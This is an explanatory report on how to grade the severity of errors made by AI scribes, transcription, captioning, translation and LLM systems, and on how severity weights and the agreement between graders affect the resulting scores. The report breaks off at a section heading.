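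Invented statements can also be hard to notice. A doctor who asks about chest pain 20 times a day may not remember whether they asked a particular patient, so an invented "no chest pain" could be as hard to catch as an omission.

The harm from an error also depends on how later readers respond to it. Suppose a patient reports chest pain. If the scribe leaves it out, a later clinician may still ask about it, but one who reads "no chest pain" has less reason to. An omission may therefore do less harm than a false denial of the same symptom, but be more likely to be missed in the first review.

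Omissions can also do more damage in total, even if each one is milder. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from 10 physicians on AI summaries of patients' records. The physicians reported missing information more often than hallucinations, and the study concluded that omissions might be the larger threat to the summaries' accuracy and usefulness. It did not compare how severe individual errors were.

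Asking an AI scribe for more detail is only a partial solution. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, longer notes tended to have fewer omissions but more false or inappropriate content, and they gave clinicians more to check.

### How often clinicians correct drafts

Grading harm "if not corrected" assumes that every error stays in the note. In the Davis pilot, physicians left 143 of the 960 notes with editing data (14.9%) unchanged, so any errors in those notes remained. They edited the other 817, but the data can't show whether they fixed the errors that mattered.

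A physician may have read an unedited note and found nothing to change, since physicians had no concerns about 68% of the 356 notes they assessed. The 14.9% figure therefore doesn't measure how often physicians miss errors, but it does show that they don't always rewrite the draft.

Physicians also differed in how much they edited. One changed an average of 1.9% of the words in the AI's notes, and another changed an average of 69.3%. Some of that difference is probably style, but a single correction rate for the whole hospital would hide a lot of variation. British family doctors reported a similar spread in *Ambient AI in primary care*. Of the 141 who used these tools, 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, and 16% said they corrected 10% of it or less.

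Many edits concern clinical facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes. About 30% of the edits involved symptoms and 27% medication, while only 7% involved tone or expressions of certainty. Clinicians sometimes deleted symptoms that nothing in the visit supported, so some would presumably catch the false denial of chest pain. But the study sampled only notes that clinicians had edited and did not count the errors that remained.

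To measure missed errors, researchers have to know where the errors are. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained deliberate errors. For each flawed draft, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to fix the error adequately, and 35–45% of the flawed drafts were sent unedited. If physicians check clinical notes the same way, grading an error's severity "if not corrected" is more realistic than assuming "the physician will catch it". But replying to patients is a different task, and these physicians had not met the patients, so they could not compare the drafts with their memory of a visit.

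### What happens after a clinician signs the note

The physician's signature is usually the last planned check, but the note remains in use for years. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that clinicians copy text from signed notes into new ones and summarise it in referrals. Billing, disease registries and other AI tools may also use it. If a note leaves out that the patient mentioned breathlessness, the next clinician may not know. A wrong dose may reappear in the next medication list.

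A severity grade is partly a forecast, because the harm an error causes depends on how the note is used later. On the day of the visit, a mistaken "no chest pain" may be harmless because the doctor knows what they asked and has already ordered the right tests. Three weeks later, an anaesthetist who has never met the patient might read the same words before an operation. If other clinicians have copied the phrase into two more notes, three people may appear to have asked about chest pain and got the same answer. An AI summary could then shorten it to "no cardiac symptoms", a broader claim than the original error.

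Later readers can also catch an error, as when a pharmacist questions the dose or a patient reads the note and objects. Sorin and Klang don't measure how often errors spread or how often someone stops them. They want researchers to trace errors from the visit through the draft and signed note to later records, and to check whether those errors affected care. Until someone does, any grade meant to include harm from later use rests largely on guesswork.

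### When one grade can serve several uses

A single grade works best when there is one kind of reader and little chance of later correction. Live captions come fairly close to this. Viewers see an error within seconds and have to recover from it themselves, so a grade based on meaning and recoverability covers most of what matters to them. One grade is also enough for errors that are equally severe on every property, such as a harmless misspelling, which is minor on all of them.

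The invented "no chest pain" is harder to grade because different users need different information about it. A developer comparing two versions of a scribe wants a grade that doesn't depend on how carefully a particular hospital checks its notes, so potential harm is a reasonable measure. A physician with two minutes to review a draft needs to see the errors that are dangerous and easy to overlook. A hospital deciding whether to deploy the scribe needs to estimate the harm that remains after review.

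A hospital could combine all of this into one grade for its own use, as long as its readers and procedures stay much the same. If it stops requiring a second check, or starts feeding signed notes into another AI system, the old grades no longer apply, even if the scribe makes the same errors.

Combined grades also make it easy to count the same safeguard twice. Suppose a physician gives "no chest pain" a 2 out of 5, expecting to delete it during review. If the hospital then halves its estimate of harm because physicians catch half of all errors, it has allowed for the review twice. Separate grades for harm and ease of detection would avoid this. The hospital could combine them later, but it can't tell from a 2 whether the physician thought the error was mild, unlikely to matter or easy to spot.

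## Whether severity can be graded reliably and adds to the error rate

Grading errors by severity takes much more work than counting them. It is worth doing only if the grades add information to the error rate and graders agree well enough that the verdict doesn't depend on who graded the errors. There is fairly good evidence that severity adds information. The evidence that graders agree is weaker, and much of their disagreement is about whether something is an error at all.

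Cohen's kappa measures how much more often two graders agree than they would by chance. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they agree perfectly. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which suits numerical scores, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the graders.

Graders can agree often by chance when one grade is very common. Suppose two graders each label 90% of errors minor and 10% major at random. They would agree on 82% of the errors, but their kappa would be about 0.

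### Clinical impact and word error rate

Ellis and colleagues tested whether WER and other text metrics reflect clinicians' judgement. They collected 298 patient utterances from 42 medical conversations, along with speech-recognition transcripts that contained errors. About 40% came from real follow-up calls made by an AI agent after cataract surgery, and the rest came from mock consultations with a family doctor. Two eye doctors compared each utterance with its transcript and chose one of three grades: no change in their understanding of the patient's condition, a change with minimal clinical impact, or one with significant clinical impact.

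WER tracked these grades only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect match. A version of WER that gives important words more weight did little better, at 0.23. The best of the 28 metrics reached 0.42. It used a small language model to check whether each version of the sentence implied the other.

In one mock consultation, a patient with shallow breathing said the swelling was in the lips and "not throat", which the software transcribed as "not so". A closing throat can be a sign of a life-threatening allergic reaction, so the doctors graded the error as significant, although the WER was only 12%. Another patient, asked about nausea, said "been feeling fine actually", which became "it's sitting fine actually". The WER was 33%, but the doctors saw no clinical impact.

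These results are about single utterances, most of them short. Ellis and colleagues left out perfect transcripts and added some with many errors, so the average WER was about 50%. The study shows that WER is a poor guide to which utterances are dangerous, but not how often a hospital would choose the wrong system if it used WER to compare two of them over thousands of consultations.

### Severity at similar error rates

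*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) compared 21 open-weight (downloadable) language models on 10,000 factual questions. LLM judges scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 in half-point steps. A wrong middle name scores 1, the wrong year for a major event scores 2, an answer built around a wrong central claim scores 3, and an invented court case scores 4.

To summarise how common severe errors are, Wang borrowed a formula that seismologists use for the sizes of earthquakes:

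log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, a sets the overall number of errors, and b sets how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. Each extra point of severity leaves a tenth as many errors if b is 1, and about a third as many if b is 0.5. A smaller b therefore means that a larger share of errors are severe (a "heavier tail").

Wang estimates b from the errors at or above a cut-off:

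b = 0.434 / (average severity of those errors − cut-off + 0.25)

For example, with a cut-off of 2.5, b is 0.96 if the average severity is 2.7 and 0.67 if it is 2.9. The software sets a separate cut-off for each model, at the value where the formula best fits that model's errors.

Wang reports that 85 of the 210 pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but values of b whose 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. That count uses what Wang calls human-consensus scores. With the LLM judges' scores alone, the count was 31. I­t is the safer figure because Wang describes a study in which three people scored 519 answers from 15 of the models, but says little about how people scored the rest.

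Wang's main example also shows how b can mislead. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got about 59% of the questions wrong, and DeepSeek's lower b (0.66 against 1.12) suggests that its errors are worse. But both models had the same rate of errors that the judges graded 3 or higher, about 4,260 per million questions, and Ministral had more errors graded 2.5 or higher (18,291 per million against 11,028).

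The two slopes are hard to compare because they cover different errors. In the full results, DeepSeek's slope includes all errors from 0.5 up, while Ministral's starts at 2.5. When Wang measured Ministral's slope from 0.5 on a subset of 4,000 questions, it was 0.53, close to DeepSeek's 0.60 in the full results.

Counting severe errors directly gives clearer evidence. On those 4,000 questions, Llama-3.1-8B had an error rate of 60.7% and Qwen3-Next-80B had 59.2%, but Llama made 39 errors graded 3 or higher and Qwen made 13. Wang compared all pairs with similar error rates this way and found significantly different counts in 58 of them. However, the largest ratio between such models on the 4,000 questions is about 3.5, well below the order of magnitude Wang describes.

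### Wang's failed checks

Several of Wang's own checks failed. Merging the scale's nine levels into seven produced a ranking of models by b that had a correlation of only 0.43 with the original ranking. With five levels, the correlation was 0.16. The ranking therefore depends on half-point distinctions, but a human rater in a pilot study could reliably tell apart only six of the nine levels.

The relationship between model size and severity also reversed when the cut-off changed. Among 14 models, larger ones had heavier tails when the software chose the cut-offs (a correlation of −0.56 between size and b), but lighter tails with a fixed cut-off of 1.5 (+0.84). Wang argues that both results are real because the cut-offs measure different parts of the distribution. That may be right, but it means that b alone is not enough to conclude that larger models make worse errors.

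The LLM judges agreed poorly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.37 for a single judge and 0.55 for the average of two. The three people in the human study agreed more closely, at 0.66 for one rater and 0.85 for the average of all three. The second judge also failed to score many of the smaller models' answers. In the subset of 4,000 questions, only 95 of Phi-3.5-mini's answers had two scores, so comparisons with small models are especially doubtful.

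The scale measures how false an answer is rather than how much harm it could do. An answer that refers to a nonexistent novel scores 4, while one that is right except for a drug dose might score only 2. Wang reports that fabrications made up 39% of the most severe errors and none of the mildest. This is partly because Wang defines the scale's top two levels as fabrication.

### When severity changes a ranking

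In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, professional translators used MQM to score ten translations, some by humans, of the same news texts in each of two language pairs. For English to German, the translations with fewer major errors also tended to have fewer minor ones, and the same four had the fewest of each, so no sensible weights could have changed which four ranked highest.

For Chinese to English, one of the human translations had the most minor errors of all ten translations but the second-fewest major ones. Counting only minor errors would have ranked it last, but the full MQM score ranked it second. In both language pairs, major errors alone gave almost the same ranking as the full score. A researcher who only wants to rank systems might therefore save time by marking only major errors.

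Weighting also brought no clear gain in Thompson and colleagues' caption study or in Nguyen and Zang's tests on whole transcriptions. But these studies asked people about overall quality or ease of recovery, and rare dangerous errors might matter more to someone deciding whether to deploy a system.

### How well people agree

The two doctors in Ellis and colleagues' study gave the same grade to 79% of the transcripts. Chance alone would have produced about 54% agreement, so the kappa was a moderate 0.54. Most disagreements were over whether an error had no impact or minimal impact. Both doctors were ophthalmologists with seven or eight years' experience, and a more varied group might agree less.

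Translation evaluators must find errors before grading them, so they have more to disagree about. Agreement figures also depend heavily on the measure. *MQM-APE* (2024) cites agreement of 0.58 for the English–German scores in *Experts, Errors, and Context* and 0.41 for the Chinese–English ones. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.21 for the same English–German annotations when comparing whole segments, which are usually sentences. Comparing the marked words instead gives 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance.

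*Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows* (Silva, Buchicchio and colleagues, 2024) examines severity separately. An expert linguist checked experienced annotators' work on customer-service emails translated from English and found the wrong severity grade in 23.8% of the annotations, including 11.6% for Korean and 43.9% for Traditional Chinese. In a later test, average kappa for the annotations as a whole ranged from 0.19 to 0.63, depending on the language and the list of error types.

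Another way to measure disagreement is to ask people to correct existing annotations. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators MQM annotations without revealing who had made them. The translators kept 81–83% of the errors they had marked themselves unchanged, but only 62–67% of those another translator had marked. When reviewing another translator's annotations, they also marked additional errors, equal to 55–59% of the number that translator had found.

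A second look improved the annotations, mostly by finding errors the first person had missed. But reviewers can trust existing annotations too much. Riley and colleagues added false errors to the annotations and labelled them major. On average, reviewers left 13% of these unchanged in the Chinese–English texts and 25% in the English–German ones, and one reviewer left 79% unchanged.

Some evaluators are also consistently harsher than others. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, the harshest of six Chinese–English evaluators gave 26% more penalty points than average and the most lenient gave 29% fewer, although the researchers had balanced the documents between them. *The Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Framework* (Mariana, Cox and Melby, 2015) found the same pattern among nine novices who marked student translations. Two certified experts scored one of those translations 66.9% and 58.3%,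 and they didn't always mark the same types of errors.

The time evaluators spend may matter even more. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, compared three sets of evaluators on the same English–Russian translations. All three sets of penalties count a major error as 5 points and a minor one as 1:

| Evaluators | Median time per segment | Errors found per segment, all translations | Penalty points per segment, human translation |
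|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's annotators | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| In-house annotators | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 10.01 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 9.38 |

The same human translation had about ten times as many penalty points when the evaluators took longer. Its rank among eight translations also fell from first to fourth with the in-house annotators and to third with the professional translators. The in-house annotators followed almost the same instructions as WMT's annotators, so the difference between those two groups came mainly from the people and the time they spent. The professional translators used a different protocol with five severity grades, which Popov and colleagues later converted into major and minor.

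Caption evaluators in Ofcom's project agreed on total scores to within 0.1 points. But two evaluators can reach the same total with different grades, because one standard error counts as much as two minor ones. In its early test, NER Buddy matched the human grade for individual errors only 71% of the time.

### How LLM judges grade severity

Ellis and colleagues also built an LLM judge that compares the transcript with what the patient said. They used 248 of the graded utterances to refine the instructions for Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept the other 50 for testing. The doctors had by then discussed their disagreements and settled on one grade for each utterance. The judge matched 90% of these grades, with a kappa of 0.816 (95% confidence interval 0.649 to 0.933).

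That is a good result, but 50 cases leave a lot of uncertainty. The judge agreed less with the doctors' original grades (kappa of 0.713 with the first doctor and 0.497 with the second). The doctors' kappa with each other on these cases was 0.505, so the judge agreed with the first doctor more than the doctors agreed with each other, and with the second about as much.

The result also applies only to that model with those instructions. With the same instructions, kappa was 0.64 for Grok 4, 0.46 for GPT-5 and 0.14 for Llama 3.1 8B. Ellis and colleagues had refined the instructions using Gemini, so the comparison wasn't fair to the other models, and newer models may do better. Still, a hospital that replaces its judge's model would need to test the judge again.

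A team using these severity grades would also need to read the grading instructions. The final version classes a change from "once a day" to "twice a day" as having minor impact, although that could double a patient's dose. A high kappa on 50 cases gives no assurance about how this kind of error is graded, because the cases may not have included one.

Wang's judges were often too harsh. A human rater reviewed 340 answers the judges had scored 2 and decided that 33.5% deserved 0 or 0.5. Some of these were correct answers with many caveats, and others used a reasonable synonym, such as "emperor" instead of "king". In a pilot with 100 answers, the judges caught every answer that a person considered severe, but only 18% of the answers they scored 2.5 or higher were that severe according to the human rater. Judges like these could help choose which answers a person should check, but they would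 make a system look more dangerous than it is.

In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models treated some errors too leniently. They asked 25 university students in China to score image captions from 0 to 100. Each caption had one wrong detail: the person's gender or age, or the colour or type of their clothing. The students gave gender errors the lowest scores, followed by colour, age and clothing type.

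GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 also gave gender errors the lowest scores, but they were too lenient about colour. The students scored colour errors 16 points lower than age errors, while these three models scored them one to four points higher than age errors. A fourth model, Doubao, broadly matched the students' order, but the differences between its scores were smaller and often not statistically significant. Sun and colleagues suggest that models have learned social norms about gender but lack the human brain's special processing of colour, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

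The task's format can also change a model's scores. GPT-4o's scores fell by about 32 points when it received the photograph instead of a correct caption, while the students' average scores changed by less than six points for every type of error. With a fixed pass mark for GPT-4o's scores, the same caption could therefore pass in one format and fail in the other.

The students are not a perfect standard either. An earlier study by van Miltenburg and colleagues found that people considered colour errors worse than gender errors. Sun and colleagues also used only eight photographs in the main experiment, and how a model grades a wrong shirt colour is weak evidence of how it would grade a wrong dose.

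Automatic graders can also be too lenient if they are trained on lenient human annotations. Silva and colleagues trained a model on existing human annotations to predict MQM scores. For chat messages translated into Korean, the model's scores averaged 76.2, while human evaluators' averaged 35.9. Silva and colleagues think the annotations used for training may have been too lenient. For Simplified Chinese, the two averages were only 1.2 points apart.

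### The least reliable boundaries between grades

For clinical transcripts, the doctors disagreed most about whether an error had no impact or minimal impact. Under the weights used earlier (1, 10 and 50), counting a harmless change as a minor error adds only one point, so a single disagreement affects the decision only if the total score is near the threshold. But it could easily reverse the decision if a hospital limited the share of transcripts with any clinical impact.

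Significant impact was easier to recognise than minimal impact, but doctors could still misjudge it. Measured against the agreed grades for the 50 test cases, the less consistent doctor had an F1 score of 0.70 for significant errors and 0.29 for minimal ones. When Fox and colleagues changed the review standard for AI scribes' notes, they found that the boundary between an acceptable summary and an error can matter more than any severity grade.

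Translation evaluators' measured disagreement is also largely about what counts as an error. Suppose a buyer tolerates 10 penalty points per 1,000 words, and an average evaluator gives a text 9. If evaluators differ as much as they did for Chinese-to-English translation, the most lenient would give it about 6.4 and the harshest about 11.3, so whether the text passed would depend on who scored it.

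The boundary between minor and major errors can also have a large effect on the score. Popov and colleagues' translators graded errors from 1 to 5, and 27% of the errors got the middle grade. The same set of errors averages 11.3 penalty points per segment if the middle grade counts as minor and 16.3 if it counts as major.

The boundary between major and critical is probably the least reliable in translation, but there is less evidence about it. *Experts, Errors, and Context* dropped the critical grade on the expectation that distinguishing it from major would be "highly subjective" for general translation. With MQM's default multipliers, changing a major error to critical adds 20 points, twice what the buyer in this example tolerates for 1,000 words. If the buyer also fails any text with a critical error, one evaluator's grading of one error can determine whether the text passes.

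Human evaluators' conventions for captions differ most visibly on when a harmless difference becomes a minor error, especially in punctuation. In the 2018 study, leaving those errors out raised the average score for automatic captions by about 1.5 percentage points, which would be enough to lift captions from 97% to above the pass mark. Confusing a standard error with a serious one, as NER Buddy did at first, changes the penalty by only half a point. A 1,500-word sample is allowed 30 penalty points, so reversing most decisions would take many such mistakes in the same direction.

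Using several evaluators makes scores more stable, as the higher ICC for Wang's three human raters shows. But averaging doesn't correct the scores if the whole group is too lenient or works too fast. Mariana and colleagues had every evaluator mark one shared translation and paired evaluators in different combinations on the rest. This let them estimate how harsh each evaluator was and adjust the scores. A buyer could do the same, but would still have to decide whose standard to use.

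## Where the weights come from

Severity grades only rank errors, so a metric also needs weights to set how much each grade counts. Under MQM's default multipliers, for example, one critical error counts as much as 25 minor ones. Two graders can agree that a wrong dose is worse than a misspelling without knowing how many misspellings should count as much as one wrong dose. Someone has to choose that number, and few schemes base it on evidence of harm.

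### From an order to an exchange rate

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, uses a classification by the psychologist S. S. Stevens to explain the difference between ordinal and ratio scales. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race, for example, don't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour. A ratio scale, such as distance, also shows how many times larger one value is than another.

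The grades from 1 to 5 that doctors gave to AI scribes' errors in Draper's study are ordinal. A grade 4 error is worse than a grade 2 error, but nothing in the definitions makes it twice as bad. A weighted sum needs a ratio scale, because it treats one grade 4 error as equal to some number of grade 2 errors. Krisper lists several ways of numbering the same five grades, and the choice can decide which of two notes is worse. Suppose one note has a single grade 4 error and another has three grade 2 errors:

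| Points for grades 1 to 5 | One grade 4 error | Three grade 2 errors | Worse note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (the linear Impact Score) | 4 | 6 | Three grade 2 errors |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 3 | Neither |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 8 | 6 | One grade 4 error |
| 0, 4.67, 17.4, 51.9, 146 (the exponential Impact Score) | 51.9 | 14.0 | One grade 4 error |

All four rows rank the grades in the same order. Five errors that the doctors consider irrelevant count as much as one that kills the patient on the linear score, but no number of them would on the exponential score.

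### Cox's objection to risk matrices

Cox (2008) criticised matrices that combine a grade for severity with a grade for frequency in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*. Krisper illustrates the problem with a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. Multiplying the grades for size and frequency gives the car 6 (2 × 3) and the plane 4 (4 × 1). The car therefore looks like the bigger problem, although it leaks 26 litres a year and the plane leaks 200. Raising the plane's frequency grade to 2 would put it ahead, but only by 8 to 6.

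Better grade definitions can't remove the problem entirely, as the blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains. Halving a hazard's probability and doubling its severity leaves the risk unchanged, so risks of equal size lie along a curve. A matrix's rectangular cells can't follow that curve, so a higher-rated cell can contain smaller risks than a lower-rated one.

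Cox found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can do worse than random choice when frequent hazards are mild and rare ones are severe. AI scribes' errors partly fit that pattern, because omissions are common and mostly mild, while hallucinations are rarer and more often severe.

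A severity-weighted score avoids half of this problem because it multiplies the weight by a count instead of a frequency grade, and twenty errors are twice as many as ten. But the total has a clear meaning only if the weights reflect how much worse one error is than another, rather than just each severity grade's position in the order.

### The ratios in use

The schemes in the table below use very different ratios. One of them is NOHARM, a benchmark that tests AI advice on medical cases. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) scores it with separate weights for mild, moderate and severe harm.

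| Scheme | Weights, mildest to worst | Errors of the second-worst grade that equal one of the worst |
|---|---|---|
| NER (captions) | 1 : 2 : 4 | 2 |
| MQM default (translation) | 1 : 5 : 25 | 5 |
| European Parliament (translation) | 1 : 3 : 30 | 10 |
| NOHARM (medical advice) | 1 : 8 : 24 | 3 |
| Exponential Impact Score (AI scribes), grades 2 to 5 | 1 : 3.7 : 11 : 31 | 2.8 |

Every scheme except NER weights the worst error 24 to 31 times as heavily as the mildest error it penalizes. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the worst grade means death in one scheme and an unusable translation in another.

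The schemes differ more in how they treat the middle grades. Suppose system X makes one error of the worst grade and system Y makes four of the second-worst. X has the higher penalty under MQM (25 to 20) and under the European Parliament's multipliers (30 to 12). Y has the higher penalty under NER (8 to 4) and NOHARM (32 to 24). An evaluator who borrows a scheme from another field therefore also adopts its ranking of X and Y.

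### Averaging the grades first

The order of the calculation can matter as much as the weights. In the Impact Score, four doctors grade each error, and Draper and colleagues average the grades before applying the exponential formula. Suppose three doctors give an error a 2 and the fourth gives it a 5, for "fatal". The average is 2.75, which scores about 12.9. If they had converted each grade to points before averaging, the error would have scored about 39.9.

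Averaging the grades before converting them to points therefore removes about two-thirds of the penalty and mostly discards the fourth doctor's warning. An error graded 1, 1, 5 and 5 averages 3 and scores 17.4, the same as an error that all four doctors graded 3. Averaging the points instead would score the disputed error 72.8 and leave the other at 17.4. On the linear score, the order makes no difference.

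Which method is better depends on why the doctors disagree. If the fourth doctor misread the note, averaging first reduces the effect of that mistake. If that doctor was the only one to notice a dangerous drug interaction, averaging first hides the most important fact about the error. An evaluator could have the doctors discuss any error whose grades differ by two or more before calculating anything.

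Wu and colleagues set an even stricter standard for severe harm. Three physicians rate each possible action, and its harm counts as severe only if all three rate it severe. Otherwise, a severe rating drops one grade. If two physicians choose severe and one chooses moderate, the weight falls from 24 to 8, whereas averaging the three weights would give about 18.7. Wu and colleagues use this rule because judgements of severe harm are noisy and carry the most weight.

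### Weights chosen by convention

Many evaluators adopt weights that others already use. *LQM* (2026), which introduces a translation metric based on levels of linguistic analysis, takes the weights 1, 5 and 25 from MQM. Lommel and colleagues recommend that weights rise exponentially with severity, to reflect the growing risk, but they offer 0, 1, 5 and 25 only as an example that users can change.

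Even the conventional weights vary. *Unify word-level and span-level tasks* (2023), an entry in a competition for automatic translation metrics, uses MQM weights of 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors. A critical error counts twice as much as a major one instead of five times, although the framework and the names of the grades are the same.

Draper and colleagues justify their exponential formula by arguing that medical harm escalates exponentially with severity and that other risk analyses have used exponential weights. These reasons support a steep curve but don't determine how steep it should be. With e as the base, a grade 5 error counts 31 times as much as a grade 2 error. In the same exponential formula, a base of 2 would make it count 15 times as much, and a base of 10 would make it count 1,111 times as much.

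The advantage of conventional weights is that laboratories using the same ones can compare their results, even if the weights are wrong. But convention gives a hospital no reason to believe that one critical error is as bad as 25 minor ones.

### Weights chosen for stable rankings

Machine-translation researchers have tested weights by how consistently they rank systems. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag and colleagues at Google fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major one. Ten was the value that the MQM standard recommended at the time. They checked the stability of the ranking under each weight by resampling, which usually means drawing many random samples from the same test results, ranking the systems on each sample and seeing how often the order changes. A weight of 5 best balanced a stable ranking with the ability to tell systems apart.

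The weight of a minor punctuation error, 0.1, was set by judgement. Such an error doesn't change the meaning and software can easily correct it, so it mainly serves to separate systems that are otherwise equal.

*Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) reports a similar test on translations of emotional user-generated content. The researchers drew two samples of 5,000 translations and compared several sets of weights. The weights 1, 5 and 10 gave the most stable ranking. They also produced scores between −100 and 0, which let the researchers reuse an existing prompt for scoring translations with a language model.

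Wu and colleagues chose their weights using a different kind of stability. They searched a grid of possible weights for a region where small changes hardly affected the ranking of AI models. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They chose the lowest weights that reached 0.95, which were 1, 8 and 24. In a ranking of 20 models without ties, a tau of 0.95 means that about five of the 190 pairs change order.

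Stability is a reasonable goal when the aim is to rank systems, because a ranking that would reverse with a different sample of texts is weak evidence of which system is better. Stability across neighbouring weights is also reassuring, because nobody then has to justify choosing 24 over 23. But Wu and colleagues compared each set of weights only with its immediate neighbours on the grid, so their test doesn't show that NOHARM's ranking would stay the same under the European Parliament's ratios.

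The objection is that stability has nothing to do with harm. Ranking systems by the average length of their output could be extremely stable and would reveal nothing about safety. Stability can even work against safety, because rare errors make scores vary more from sample to sample. Suppose a system makes an average of 100 minor errors and one critical error per sample, and the errors occur independently. If a minor error has a weight of 1 and a critical error has a weight of w, the variance of the total penalty is

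Variance = 100 + w²

Critical errors cause 20% of that variance if w is 5, 86% if w is 25 and 99% if w is 100. An evaluator who wants stable scores therefore has a reason to give critical errors a low weight simply because they are rare. Rarity is the wrong reason to lower the weight when the score will inform a deployment decision, and it is better to test more texts or report critical errors separately.

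### Weights fitted to people's judgements

Evaluators can also derive the weights from people's opinions of whole texts. They have experts rate a set of texts, count the errors of each severity, and find the weights that best predict the ratings. If each extra minor error lowers the rating by half a point and each major error lowers it by three points, a major error gets six times the weight of a minor one. A simpler check is to have evaluators flag any text whose score differs from their own impression of it, as a large translation buyer quoted by Lommel and colleagues did.

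Transius, a centre for legal and institutional translation at the University of Geneva, calibrates the total score rather than the individual weights. Its evaluators penalize each error according to its impact. The centre matches the average penalty per 1,000 words to overall quality levels, based on what international institutions expect of professional translators. This makes a total of, say, 12 points easier to interpret, but it doesn't test whether the penalties are in the right proportion to each other.

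An advantage of fitted weights is that they draw on evidence from people who use or know the texts. But those people can penalise only what they notice. A deaf viewer who reads "50%" where the speaker said "15%" may give the caption full marks, so weights fitted to viewers' ratings could make the most misleading errors look harmless. Experts who check the text against its source avoid this problem, but they still can't provide much evidence about rare errors. If only two of 200 rated texts contain a critical error, the weight for critical errors depends on the ratings of those two texts.

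### Weights from trade-offs and costs

A more direct method is to have people state how much worse one kind of error is than another. Buyers do this indirectly when they answer Lommel and colleagues' calibration questions. A buyer who would accept either ten minor errors or two major ones is treating a major error as five times as bad as a minor one. If a buyer would not accept even one critical error, no ordinary weight can express that, and the buyer needs a limit on severe errors instead.

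A hospital could do something similar with clinicians. It might show them one note with a wrong dose and another with five missing details of family history, and ask which they would rather find in a patient's record. It would then raise the number of missing details until the clinicians found the notes equally bad. If that happened at 40, a wrong dose would have 40 times the weight of a missing detail. The choice is hypothetical, but comparing actual errors is probably easier than choosing a multiplier for the word "critical".

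Their answers could still depend on how the hospital worded the question. Krisper notes that people avoid the ends of a scale and judge the same risk differently depending on how it is presented. The hospital could check for this by starting some clinicians at five missing details and others at 200.

Basing weights on measured correction times reduces the reliance on opinion. If staff take ten seconds to correct a misspelling and two minutes to restore a missing medication, the weights are 1 and 12. Seconds are on a ratio scale, so adding them makes sense. These weights would help a hospital estimate its editing workload but not harm to patients, because a dangerous dosing error takes only a few seconds to correct.

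None of the five schemes in the table of ratios derives its weights from measurements of harm. Krisper recommends using ranges in real units instead of grades when the numbers are uncertain. A hospital that thinks a wrong dose is between 20 and 500 times as bad as a misspelling could calculate the score at both ends of the range. If the output passes at both ends or fails at both, a more precise weight would not change the decision.

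### How much weighting can change

Sometimes the choice of weights hardly affects the result. Consider a test in which every question has a weight and every answer is right or wrong. The weighted error rate is the total weight of the questions the system got wrong, divided by the total weight of all the questions. Comparing it with the raw error rate gives

Weighted rate / raw rate = average weight of wrong answers / average weight of all questions

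The average weight of the wrong answers can't exceed the largest weight. The weighted rate therefore can't exceed the raw rate by a factor of more than

Largest weight / average weight of all questions

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) gives an example from an AI system that answers questions about British building rules. Questions about life safety had a weight of 3, questions about compliance 2 and general questions 1. The 150 questions had a total weight of 386, or an average of 2.57, so weighting could multiply the error rate by at most 3 / 2.57, or about 1.17. An error rate of 20% could therefore rise to 23.3% at most.

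In practice, weighting had a much smaller effect. Across 97 runs, it raised the error rate by an average of half a percentage point, or about 4% of its value. For 87 of the 95 runs with full records, the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. This is only weak evidence that the system's errors were spread evenly across the three kinds of question, because the weights varied too little for uneven errors to change the rate much. The average weight was 2.57, so at least 57% of the questions must have had the top weight.

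The limit is much higher when heavily weighted questions are rare. If one question in 150 had a weight of 25 and the others a weight of 1, the average would be 1.16, and the weighted rate could be more than 21 times the raw rate. An evaluator can calculate this limit before running the test and then decide whether grading the questions is worth the effort.

A similar limit applies to errors in captions, translations and notes. The severity-weighted score equals the error rate multiplied by the average weight of an error. Under NER, a serious error, the heaviest grade, has four times the weight of a minor error, the lightest. If one set of captions has more than four times the error rate of another, it will therefore have the higher penalty whatever the mix of grades. Under MQM's default multipliers, leaving out neutral errors, the error rate would have to be more than 25 times as high to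 guarantee a higher penalty.

### A sensitivity test for any evaluator

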